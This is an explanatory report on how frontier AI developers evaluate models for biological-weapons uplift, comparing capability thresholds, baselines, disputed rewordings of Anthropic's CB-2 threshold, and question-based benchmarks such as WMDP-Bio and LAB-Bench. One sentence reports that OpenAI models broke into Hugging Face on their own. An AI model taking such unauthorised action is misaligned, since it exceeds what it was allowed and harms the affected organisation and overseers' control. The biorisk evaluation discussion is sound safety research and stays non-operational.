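# How frontier AI developers test their models for dangerous biological capabilities and decide when to restrict them

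## Why developers test for biological danger, and how the practice spread

Before releasing a new model, the leading AI companies test whether it could help someone build or use a biological weapon. The testing covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google DeepMind's Gemini. Each of these developers describes in advance a level of biological ability, called a capability threshold, at which it will add safeguards. It then tests the model, judges whether the model is near that level, and restricts it if so. Most of what outsiders know about the process comes from system cards, the documents in which developers report the safety tests of their released models.

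AI companies began publishing policies of this kind only in September 2023. By November 2026, a single OpenAI system card included sixteen pages on biological capabilities.

### What a model could add

Biological attacks are extremely rare. One common explanation is that people who want to commit mass murder seldom have the training and resources to do it with a pathogen. Transformer's article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* starts from this explanation. A capable chatbot might give such people some of the skill they lack. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a former biologist, wrote in an essay earlier in 2026 that "renting a powerful AI gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". He also fears that AI could help people who already have the expertise do more damage.

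Developers call the extra danger from a model "uplift", meaning how much better people do a task with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have. A model that repeats what a search engine finds in a minute adds almost no uplift, even if its text looks alarming. A claim of uplift therefore needs a baseline for comparison, either human scores or the scores of people working without the model.

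Carrying out a biological attack broadly involves planning, acquiring materials, production and release. OpenAI's long-form biology questions cover five stages, from ideation to release, according to a late 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

A chatbot can help a good deal with planning, because planning is mostly reading and deciding. Jasper Götting is a researcher at SecureBio, a nonprofit that writes many of the biological tests now in use. He told the publication Transformer that typing a question and getting a synthesised answer is starkly different from searching for the pieces of that answer and probably failing to find them.

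Acquiring materials takes money, suppliers and somewhere to work. A model cannot provide a sample or a laboratory. It can help a person organise purchases and contractors, as biosecurity experts told the New York Times (summarised in SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons*, 2026). Some barriers at this stage have nothing to do with AI. For example, companies that sell made-to-order DNA can check orders against databases of dangerous sequences.

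Production happens in a wet lab, a laboratory where people do physical biological work. Written instructions leave out much of what an experienced worker has learned through practice, and experiments fail for reasons the instructions do not list. A chatbot cannot do the physical work, but it can suggest why a step went wrong. OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that detailed step-by-step instructions and wet-lab troubleshooting "can be risky in the wrong hands", and that it trains its models to withhold that level of detail from the general public.

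Evaluators understand the release stage least. Most tests measure how well a model guides someone through designing and producing a pathogen, and Götting told Transformer that the operational side has been studied less. The usual historical example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995 with sarin, a nerve agent. Although the attack was chemical rather than biological, it illustrates the problem of release, because the group managed to make the sarin but delivered it badly. The attack killed 13 or 14 people, depending on the account, while a competent release might have killed hundreds. A test of laboratory knowledge would not show whether a model could have improved the group's logistics.

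The concern also extends beyond chatbots to biological design tools, specialised models that predict the structure of proteins, design new ones or estimate the effect of a mutation. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is the best known. Transformer argues that someone who wanted to create a dangerous novel organism would need such tools, which are currently hard to use without training. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, expects that within a few years people will put questions to AI agents that run a suite of specialised tools and explain the results in ordinary language. Most of the tools are open-source and have no guardrails. If Moulange is right, testing only what a chatbot knows will miss part of what it can do. Evaluators have begun to test whether general models can operate design tools.

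No developer can run the whole sequence as an experiment. Nobody can ethically or safely have a test subject build a weapon, as Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biology at the think tank RAND, points out in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, a Financial Times report of September 2026. In cybersecurity, an evaluator can let a model attack a simulated network and watch what happens, but detecting a comparable jump in ability in biology would typically take "costly and slow wet-lab experiments", according to Götting. Developers therefore rely heavily on substitutes, above all benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), who build such benchmarks, write in *SecureBio AI*, a review of their nonprofit's work, that how far a benchmark score translates into real-world risk "remains an open question".

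### Why developers settled on biology

The plainest reason to test for biological danger is the severity of the possible harm. Amodei has said that biological weapons worry him most because they are so destructive and so hard to defend against. Another reason is that developers can't count on learning from accidents. Aviation and nuclear power became safer partly that way, but Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that the approach is poorly suited to harms that may be irreversible or global, and they give AI-enabled biological weapons as one of their examples. OpenAI likewise wrote in June 2025 that it would not be acceptable to wait for a biological event before deciding how strong its safeguards should be.

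The second reason is that biology is dual-use, meaning the same knowledge can serve legitimate science or cause harm. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious activity on the company's models, told the Financial Times that the information needed to create a bioweapon is also used to make an antidote or a vaccine. OpenAI says that reasoning over biological data, predicting chemical reactions and guiding experiments all speed up drug discovery but could also help a weapons project. A developer can block questions about hijacking a bus with little loss to anyone, but removing virology from a model would also hinder people who design vaccines. Some scientists have warned that tighter restrictions would hold back medicine. Developers therefore want to know how dangerous a model is before they decide how much useful biology to withhold.

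Developers also agreed early on what to look for. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published policies as of December 2025. Eleven include biological or biochemical weapons among the risks they consider. The exception is Cohere, whose policy concentrates on risks such as malware and discriminatory outputs. The wording varies considerably, but several policies describe both a model helping someone with basic training produce a known agent and a model helping an expert produce a new one. These shared concerns made shared tests possible, and Mueller and Donoughe report that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited SecureBio's evaluations in model cards or risk frameworks.

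### The sceptical case

Sceptics point out that biological attacks have stayed extremely rare even though many more people have advanced training now than 25 years ago. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences every year. The anthrax letters of 2001, which Transformer calls the deadliest bioweapon in modern US history, killed five people. Steph Batalis, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concludes that people with the skill to carry out an attack do not necessarily want to.

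This is good evidence that expertise alone does not produce attackers. It is less relevant to Amodei's worry about people who already have the motive but lack the training. The number of harmless biologists is little help in estimating how many such people exist or what they would do with a patient AI tutor. The record is also short, and a low rate of small attacks is weak evidence about the chance of a very large one.

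Another objection, which the companies have made themselves, is that chatbots only repeat what anyone can look up. In April 2026 the New York Times reported that biosecurity experts who stress-test chatbots had received detailed and alarming answers. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said that one chatbot "was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". According to SFist, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the outputs reflect publicly available information and do not enable real-world harm, though they acknowledged continuing risks. That reply is somewhat at odds with their own precautions. Public facts can still give uplift if finding, sorting and applying them was the hard part, which is Götting's view. The dispute is empirical, and transcripts of frightening answers cannot settle it because they do not show what people could do without the chatbot.

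Experts in the same April report said that an attack would still take significant expertise beyond a chatbot's instructions. OpenAI accepts that access to laboratories and sensitive materials remains a barrier, but says it is "not absolute".

Some recent evidence weakens the assumption that skill, motive and AI use rarely coincide. University of Cambridge researchers found in July 2026 that Boko Haram militants had used several chatbots for combat operations and weapons engineering, though the reported examples concern explosives, not biology. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). The second case is more relevant because it involves trained people, but it is one company's account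 of its own users, and "could support" does not establish what they intended.

Scientists remain divided about the danger. Relman told the Financial Times that there is no scientific consensus yet on the level of risk, although he considers researchers and policymakers unprepared. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), published in its Japanese edition, reported the same month that quite a few scientists consider present measures sufficient. The risk depends on what attackers lack. Better models raise it more or less directly if attackers lack expertise, but much of the improvement in models makes little difference if they lack motive, manual skill or materials. Developers test because they do not know which is true, and because underestimating the risk would do far more harm than overestimating it.

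### From the first policies to routine testing

METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and Anthropic published the first company policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies, and four more later made the same promise. The number of policies METR compared rose from three in its first comparison, in August 2024, to twelve in December 2025.

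Early test results were mild, but later ones were more concerning. OpenAI rated its 2024 models o1-preview and o1-mini as "medium" risk because they could help experts with the operational planning of known biological threats. In early 2025 it wrote that models such as the one behind its deep research product, tested before safeguards were added, were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices with such threats. By June 2025 OpenAI expected its upcoming models to reach High, the lower of its two biological thresholds, and was already running regular biological tests on models during training.

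Anthropic switched on stricter safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in July and GPT-5 as High in August. Both companies acted as a precaution because they could no longer confidently say that their models had not crossed the threshold, though neither claimed to have proved that they had. As a result, developers who once used biological test scores to show that a model was safe enough to release without special measures now mostly use them to judge how strict those measures should be and whether the next threshold is close.

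A small industry of outside evaluators also emerged. According to Mueller and Donoughe, SecureBio's AI team tripled its headcount in 2025, licensed its tests to several developers, and won both a research contract from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and a role in an evaluation contract for the EU's AI Office.

In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were stepping up their biological testing, access controls and other safeguards in response to events in cybersecurity. Anthropic's Mythos model had caused alarm earlier in the year over its hacking ability, and in July OpenAI's models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face on their own. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that develops benchmarks, said he expected a comparable moment for biology within the next year, though no measured jump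 in biological capability supports that forecast yet. All three companies now run trusted access schemes, which give vetted organisations a model with fewer biological restrictions. The restrictions for everyone else can be broad. The Irish Times reported that Fable, Anthropic's leading model at the time, passed most biology and chemistry requests to an older model, Opus 4.8.

Governments have also put in money. In the autumn of 2026, the United Kingdom set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public funding and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, with Google DeepMind as a research partner, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The lab aims to speed up medical research with AI and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

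Two releases from late 2026 illustrate routine testing. Google's October report on Gemini 4 Argon has a chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which covers threat modelling, an assessment against Google's thresholds and independent external testing. SecureBio received access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and delivered its final findings on 13 November, before OpenAI released the model on 17 November. SecureBio concluded in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that the model remained highly capable in biology, with mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step up.

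### Who tests and who reports

Much less is known about testing outside the three largest developers. The broadest recent comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. The risk assessment grade covers dangerous-capability tests, trials with people and outside review. It spans every kind of severe risk, so it is only a rough guide to biological testing, and it averages personal judgements that the institute keeps confidential. The table lists this grade alongside each company's policy and reported biological testing. Entries in the third column that give a 2025 model come from the institute's comparison late that year and describe an older generation.

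| Developer | Published policy | Biological testing reported | Risk assessment grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | GPT-6.2 (November 2026): separate sets of tests for its High and Critical thresholds | C+ |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025): virology, laboratory skills and computational biology, with methods and baselines | C+ |
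| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026): threshold assessment, further benchmarks and external testing | C+ |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Llama 4 (2025): a statement that tests took place, without methods or scope | D+ |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Grok 4 (2025): scores on four biology and chemistry benchmarks, with no classification against a threshold | D- |
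| Mistral | No full policy | Not covered in the 2025 comparison | F |
| Z.ai | None | GLM-4.6 (2025): no mention | F |
| Alibaba | None | Qwen3-Max (2025): no mention | F |
| DeepSeek | None | R1 (2025): no mention | F |

OpenAI and Google are the easiest developers to check, because both published long documents in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the tests for its High threshold separately from those for Critical, its upper threshold. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes several evaluations that he had not seen before, including one in which the model tries to predict which hypotheses an unpublished experiment will support. OpenAI concluded that both models in the release, Astra and Sol, meet its High threshold for biology and chemistry. Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon is 217 pages long, but the blogger thezvi,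 in *Gemini 4 Argon*, complained that he often found scores with no way to tell what they meant.

Meta and xAI fall in the middle. Meta's policy describes its biological scenarios in some detail, and the Future of Life Institute credits the company with a fuller account of its threat modelling in 2026. For Llama 4, though, Meta said only that it had run expert-designed evaluations of whether the model could help malicious actors, which is too little for a reader to judge them. xAI (SpaceXAI in recent press reports) published scores and relied more on numerical thresholds than most of its competitors do, but the institute found no procedure that connects a breach of those thresholds to a decision about release.

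Companies with blanks at the bottom of the table may still test in private without publishing anything. The Future of Life Institute also warns against a simple comparison between American and Chinese firms. Voluntary commitments are common in the United States, whereas Chinese companies must follow binding national rules on matters such as security assessments before deployment and the labelling of AI-generated content. Chinese companies also often follow draft standards before those take effect. None of the binding rules yet explicitly addresses frontier risks, so complying with them would not produce a biological assessment. This context does not apply to Mistral, which is based in the European Union, a jurisdiction that has gone further than most in regulating AI. Mistral received the lowest overall score of the nine companies.

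A company can also publish a policy that commits it to very little. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve company policies against 65 criteria adapted from high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have done better by adopting practices already in use. Much of the shortfall came from phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" at the points where a company would have to act. The study scored only written policies, and companies may do more or less than they have written.

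Companies have since weakened some of those written promises. In December 2025 METR counted eight policies with conditions for halting development. Seven months later the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. Testing at the leading companies has nonetheless become more thorough over the same period.

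Outside organizations can fill a few of the gaps. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) introduced regular measurements of how models from ten developers respond to 542 biology prompts, ranging from harmless questions to the most dangerous topics. The test is repeated because the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. The test measures willingness to answer, and a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it.

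## Writing down the threshold before testing

A test score means little without a definition of what counts as dangerous, so the leading developers write one down before they test. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls this an if-then commitment, because reaching the stated level triggers stricter safeguards. OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, well before its models came near the levels that now concern it, and says it wanted a guide for spotting progress and planning how to respond. A company that starts work on safeguards only once it has a dangerous model must either hold that model back or release it without them.

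Commercial pressure is another reason to set the threshold before testing. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects companies to rationalise when a release is close. He argues that a company should keep to its threshold even when it thinks a crossing "should not count", because commitments exist for those cases.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company starts from a harm and works back to the model. It tracks a type of capability closely only if the resulting risk meets five criteria:

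- OpenAI can describe a plausible path from frontier AI to the harm.
- It can measure the abilities involved.
- The harm is severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- The harm is "net new", meaning that the same people could not cause it at the same scale or cost with tools from about 2021 and no frontier AI.
- The harm takes effect at once, or nobody has a feasible way to remedy it.

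Staff then write a threat model, which describes who could cause the harm and how, and derive the capability threshold from it. An internal group of company leaders approves the threat model. Staff wait for this approval before choosing tests and giving some of them indicative thresholds, which are scores that suggest a model may have reached the capability threshold.

The threshold is described in words rather than set as a test score because tests go out of date. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped naming in advance the tests that would decide whether a model had crossed the threshold, on the grounds that fixed tests might miss new risks or indicate danger too early. It now requires an argument based on the best evidence available at the time. But a description leaves more room for interpretation than a score does.

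### Four choices in each definition

A biological threshold specifies who gets help, what kind of threat they get help with, how much help counts, and what the developer compares that help with. The table breaks six definitions into these four parts. OpenAI's come from the April 2025 edition of its framework, and Anthropic's from the July 2026 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Google DeepMind's and Meta's come from *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, a brief by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include most of the large American developers. The brief gives the two companies' wording as of May 2025, which may have changed since.

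| Threshold | Who gets help | Kind of threat | How much help | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "Novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Known biological or chemical threats | Meaningful assistance that enables them to create the threat | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | A highly dangerous novel threat; for a model working alone, also a regulated agent | Enough for the expert to develop the threat, or a full engineering or synthesis cycle without human intervention | No stated baseline |
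| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | Chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Significant help to make or obtain the weapon and deploy it | No baseline in the definition |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | Novel weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more | A working substitute for one of the world's few hundred leading specialists, from design to deployment | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
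| Google DeepMind (May 2025) | A low-resourced actor | A mass casualty event | Significant assistance with dual-use protocols that substantially increases the actor's ability to cause the event | No stated baseline |
| Meta (May 2025) | Small cells with low or moderate skill | Complex chemical and biological work | Enough ability to succeed at the work, or to carry out complex wet-lab protocols consistently | Publicly available research and tools |

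xAI's heavier reliance on numerical thresholds fits this pattern less easily. A number settles in advance how high a score is too high, but it doesn't tell a reader which attacker or weapon the score represents.

OpenAI's row may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the company was rewriting its framework after its Astra model neared the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The two biological levels were still in use on 30 October, when OpenAI classified a specialised biology model as High, one level below Critical, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026).

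OpenAI's "novice" has some scientific education and resembles the person Microsoft calls a "medium-skilled actor", someone with a STEM education. Microsoft's policy, as the Frontier Model Forum reproduces it, has a separate, higher level for models that significantly lower the barriers for a low-skilled person. OpenAI has no equivalent level. Google DeepMind defines the attacker by resources and does not specify skill, so its wording could cover a well-trained biologist with few resources.

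The definitions also differ in how much of an attack they cover. A model meets OpenAI's High threshold if it can help a novice create the threat. Anthropic's CB-1 also requires help with deployment, the stage that evaluators understand least. Under a literal reading, a model that could guide someone through production but not release might reach High without reaching CB-1. The difference matters less if a developer assumes that anyone who can make a weapon will find some way to release it.

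The size of the harm varies even between one company's documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, repeats the definitions of High and Critical almost word for word as its second and third risk tiers. But it covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, a far lower threshold than the thousands of deaths in the *Preparedness Framework*. A "known biological threat" could therefore mean a much smaller attack in the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

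Developers don't specify how much help a model must give to cross a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum found that all the policies it compared call the relevant uplift "significant", "meaningful" or "material", leaving developers to judge what those words mean. ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, points out that OpenAI's High threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices to create a threat or enabling all of them. These readings require very different evidence. If a model enabled one novice in 10,000, a trial with 100 participants would almost certainly record no successes, but the model would enable about 100 people if a million novices used it.

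Some developers require reliability in their definitions. Amazon's refers to a non-expert who can "reliably" produce and deploy a weapon, and Meta's refers to people who can "consistently" carry out laboratory protocols. The Frontier Model Forum considers this useful because it accounts for practical feasibility. Requiring reliability also sets a demanding standard, since an attacker with time and materials can fail repeatedly and needs to succeed only once.

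### Comparing a model with the tools of 2021

For its High threshold, OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with a novice who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. The second novice can use the search engines, scientific papers and software of the time, but not ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. The year follows from the "net new" criterion, which is based on what people could do without frontier AI.

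A hypothetical example with invented figures shows how much the year matters. An evaluator gives a harmless laboratory task to three groups of 100 novices. The first group has the tools of 2021, the second has today's internet and rival AI models, and the third has those plus the new model. A year later, the evaluator repeats the trial with a newer model and better rivals.

| | Successes with 2021 tools | Successes with today's internet and rival models | Successes with the new model | Uplift over 2021 | Uplift over today |
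|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 5 | 30 | 40 | 35 points | 10 points |
| Second year | 5 | 50 | 60 | 55 points | 10 points |

The choice of baseline doesn't affect how often the new model's users succeed, but it changes the measured uplift. In the first year, the uplift is three and a half times as large against the tools of 2021 as against today's alternatives. If *m* is the success rate with the new model, *b* the rate with the 2021 tools and *c* the rate with today's alternatives, the two uplifts are *m* − *b* and *m* − *c*. The difference between them is *c* − *b*, which depends only on how much the alternatives have improved since 2021.

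The main argument for a fixed baseline is that uplift over current alternatives can stay the same even as novices become far more capable, as happens in the second year. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a "shifting goalpost" and warns that it could hide a dangerous rise in absolute capability. The problem is worse if every developer counts its rivals' models in the baseline, because each could truthfully report a small uplift while together they made biological weapons much easier to produce.

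A current baseline is better for judging what a restriction would achieve. If the developer in the first row withholds its model, novices can still use rival models, so their success rate falls from 40% to 30%, not to 5%. Legitimate scientists also lose whatever the model would have added to their work. This argument depends, though, on what novices can actually get from the rival models. One that refuses dangerous requests, and whose safeguards hold, adds little to the real baseline.

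A fixed year also becomes less useful over time. As general models improve, more of them will beat the tools of 2021 by a wide margin, and the comparison will no longer help a developer tell them apart. The Frontier Model Forum thinks a fixed baseline may be too inflexible in the long term and considers the right choice an open question. Evaluators also find it increasingly hard to recreate the conditions of 2021, because ordinary search engines now include AI-generated answers.

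OpenAI does not apply the baseline consistently in its documents. The *Frontier Governance Framework* repeats the comparison with 2021, but its example, information that a non-specialist would struggle to find on the open internet or in manuals, gives no date. An evaluator who follows the example literally could compare the model with today's internet and measure less uplift than the definition implies.

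Anthropic chose a later year. In the Claude Opus 4.8 system card, it says it measures uplift against what a well-resourced team could do without frontier models, and gives the best models of 2023 as an example of what that team could use. These include GPT-4, so a new model would probably show somewhat less uplift under Anthropic's baseline than under OpenAI's. Anthropic's earlier threshold for known weapons, as of May 2025, compared full access to the model with the online resources of 2023, and assumed an attacker with funding, up to a year to spend and no specialised expertise at the start. The current CB-1 definition omits those details.

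A developer can use different baselines for different purposes. thezvi praised Anthropic's August 2026 risk report for estimating both the absolute risk from its models and the marginal risk they add, given that other companies' models exist. The absolute figure shows whether the technology has become dangerous, while the marginal figure helps the company judge how much difference its own decision makes.

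### Thresholds on capability and on outcome

Developers can also choose between capability thresholds and outcome thresholds. A capability threshold describes something the model can do, such as design a novel pathogen without human help. An outcome threshold is based on how much the model would contribute to a harmful scenario, such as a non-expert making a biological weapon.

The Frontier Model Forum compares both with two alternatives. A compute threshold limits the computing power used to train a model. Computing power is easy to measure, but more of it does not always mean more danger. A risk threshold sets a maximum probability and severity of harm. This is the most direct approach and the hardest to apply, because nobody can reliably estimate the chance of a biological attack that has never happened.

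Capability thresholds became the most common choice because they avoid the worst of both problems. Evaluators can break an ability into parts and test them. For the threshold on helping non-experts, the forum suggests testing whether a model is significantly better than other resources at scientific reasoning about threats, acquiring materials, designing and formulating a weapon, releasing it, and running biological research on its own. But a model with all these abilities may still cause little additional harm if the attacker lacks a laboratory or dangerous materials. The forum therefore treats crossing the threshold mainly as a reason for further assessment or stronger safeguards.

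An outcome threshold takes those other barriers into account. Meta defines threat scenarios and assigns a risk level according to how much the model helps someone complete them. This ties the tests more closely to real harm, but the developer has to make the scenarios realistic enough to test and choose the right ones, since a model could pass every assessment and still help someone cause harm in a way that none of them covers.

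In practice the two types overlap. Google DeepMind's definition combines a capability (help with scientific protocols) with an outcome (a substantial increase in the ability to cause mass casualties). CB-1 similarly requires both help and the potential for catastrophic damage. A developer using a mixed threshold has to show more before declaring that a model has crossed it, and a critic can reasonably ask which part of the definition the model failed to meet.

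### How Anthropic reworded CB-2

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons has had three versions in 14 months. The March 2025 version covered substantial uplift to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. The February 2026 edition of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced this with significant help to threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, in making or acquiring weapons and deploying them. The weapons had to be capable of far more damage than COVID-19 caused.

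The current version took effect on 26 May 2026. To meet the threshold, a model must now be able to substitute for the rare human expertise that Anthropic considers the main barrier to novel weapons. With such a model, a well-resourced team could complete every step from designing an agent to deploying it without recruiting one of a few hundred leading specialists. The possible harm need only be comparable to that of COVID-19.

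Anthropic (2026) briefly justified the revision in its public log of policy changes, writing that it would "better track the threat model of concern". In the Opus 4.8 system card, the company called the change a clarification of what it had always meant. It added that its earlier arguments for why models had not crossed the old threshold would also apply to the new one.

Critics dispute that the change is a "clarification". thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, says the new threshold is strictly harder to reach and that the change weakens the policy. He objects that Anthropic now counts only whether a model can replace leading specialists and ignores other kinds of help. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, also concludes that the revision raises the threshold. It questions whether Anthropic should have relied on its earlier verdict on a stronger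 model, Claude Mythos Preview, when the definition behind that verdict had changed.

A model that could replace a leading specialist in creating a weapon as damaging as COVID-19 would meet the new definition but not the old one, which required far greater damage, so the new definition is not "strictly harder" to meet. The critics are right, however, that it requires the model to provide more help. A model can significantly help a team of experts by saving them months of work without replacing any of them. Anthropic acknowledged in the Opus 4.8 system card that it was uncertain how much the model might speed up weapons development by people with expertise, and that uncertainty matters less under the new definition than it did under the old one.

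Anthropic's assurance about its earlier arguments does not answer this criticism, because it does not cover the disputed case of a model that would have crossed the old threshold but does not cross the new one. Models that fell short of the old threshold would be expected to fall short of the new one too if it had become harder to reach.

### Whether developers move the threshold as models approach it

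This dispute stems from a general suspicion that a definition of danger does not constrain a developer that can rewrite it whenever a model gets close. thezvi expects Anthropic and other leading developers to change or otherwise get around a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. He also expects them to treat a model as having crossed the threshold if it is obviously dangerous but technically falls short.

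Anthropic had little reason to loosen the CB-2 threshold for Opus 4.8, although the timing of the change looks suspicious. The new wording took effect two days before Anthropic released the model's system card, which *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of a later model, dates to 28 May 2026. But Opus 4.8 was less capable overall than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had already judged to fall short of the old threshold.

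Later events strengthen the objection. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic accepted that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant actors but concluded that they did not meet the new threshold, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Significant help was the central test in the February wording. The models would not automatically have met that earlier threshold, because it also required potential damage far beyond COVID-19, but Anthropic would have found it harder to argue that they fell short.

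OpenAI, by contrast, wrote its current definition of High in April 2025 and kept it that summer, when it began to classify models at that level. It was still applying the level to new models more than a year later. This is only partly reassuring, because the pressure to rewrite a definition is greatest where crossing it would be most disruptive. High lets a company release a model with safeguards, whereas Critical would be much more disruptive.

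Developers reply that early wording proved too vague to apply. A well-documented example from outside biology is Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. In February 2026 the company set it at the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the overall rate of progress or the productivity of individual researchers, which are very different. Anthropic chose the first meaning in April, then revised the definition again in July because it had "proven difficult to operationalize".

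The old CB-2 wording had similar gaps. It did not specify how much help counted as significant, what resources a moderately resourced team had, or how much worse than COVID-19 the damage had to be. The new version gives examples of the team's budget and training, the number of specialists, and the scale of harm. An evaluator can design a test around those details, for instance by comparing the model's work with that of leading experts.

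Vagueness justifies making a definition more precise, but not more lenient. Anthropic could have specified the team and the baseline while still counting significant help that fell short of replacing a specialist. Anthropic says it had always meant replacing a specialist, which may be true, but outsiders cannot verify that from the earlier text.

No critic quoted here argues that developers should never change their thresholds. OpenAI called its first framework a living document, and Anthropic calls its policy the same. thezvi accepts that companies must sometimes loosen their rules, because a company that could never do so would avoid strict rules from the start. He wants a much higher bar for changes, especially when a release is pending. As a safeguard, a developer could judge its next model under both the old and the new wording and publish both verdicts, so that readers could see whether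 the rewording had changed the result.

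## Question-and-answer tests of biological knowledge

After defining its threshold, a developer usually starts gathering evidence with written exams, comparing the model's score with those of human experts. In mid-2025, automatically marked exams made up about 40% of the biological evaluations that Anthropic reported for its newest model, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. These estimates come from *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review of eight companies' tests for the research group Epoch AI.

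The tests have moved from textbook facts towards laboratory practice. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), one of the main obstacles for a novice is probably learning to work in a wet lab, especially troubleshooting and tacit knowledge (the know-how that written instructions leave out). In most of the newer tests, the model is therefore given a description of an experiment that has gone wrong and must identify the cause or the remedy.

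### WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench

The Center for AI Safety led the development of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. The biology part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 questions. WMDP's designers wanted to help researchers make models "unlearn" dangerous facts, which may explain why the questions are little like laboratory work. Ho and Berg compare many of them to a science quiz.

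FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for science, made LAB-Bench to test whether models could be useful research assistants. It is also multiple-choice, and developers often report results for only some of its parts. One part, Cloning Scenarios, covers the routine work of cutting, joining and copying DNA. For another, ProtocolQA, FutureHouse inserted errors into published laboratory protocols and asked how to fix them.

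ProtocolQA is closer to laboratory work than WMDP-Bio, but Ho and Berg doubt that the errors inserted into its protocols resemble the mistakes people make in the lab. They also point out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol. LAB-Bench, which includes ProtocolQA, was not designed to measure dangerous abilities, so a high score mostly indicates general competence in biology.

Both tests soon became too easy for the models. In early 2023, models mostly scored below human experts on public multiple-choice biology exams. By mid-2025, they clearly outscored the experts on most of these exams and were approaching perfect scores.

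### How the answer format changes a score

Some of that rapid rise reflects the multiple-choice format, which gives credit for lucky guesses and partial knowledge. A harmless invented question shows how much the format matters. A baker leaves bread dough to rise for two hours in a cold kitchen, and it barely grows, but a spoonful of the same yeast foams well in warm, sugared water.

In a multiple-choice version, the candidate picks the likeliest cause from four: dead yeast, cold dough, too little salt or too much kneading. In a select-all version, the candidate sees five statements and must mark every true one:

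- The yeast is dead.
- The dough is too cold.
- A longer wait would help.
- A warmer room would help.
- Extra salt would help.

The three statements about cold, time and warmth are true. In an open-ended version, the candidate sees no options and has to explain the problem and suggest a remedy.

| Format | Random guesser | Someone who knows only that the yeast is alive |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, four options | 25% | 33% |
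| Select-all, five statements | 3% | 6% |
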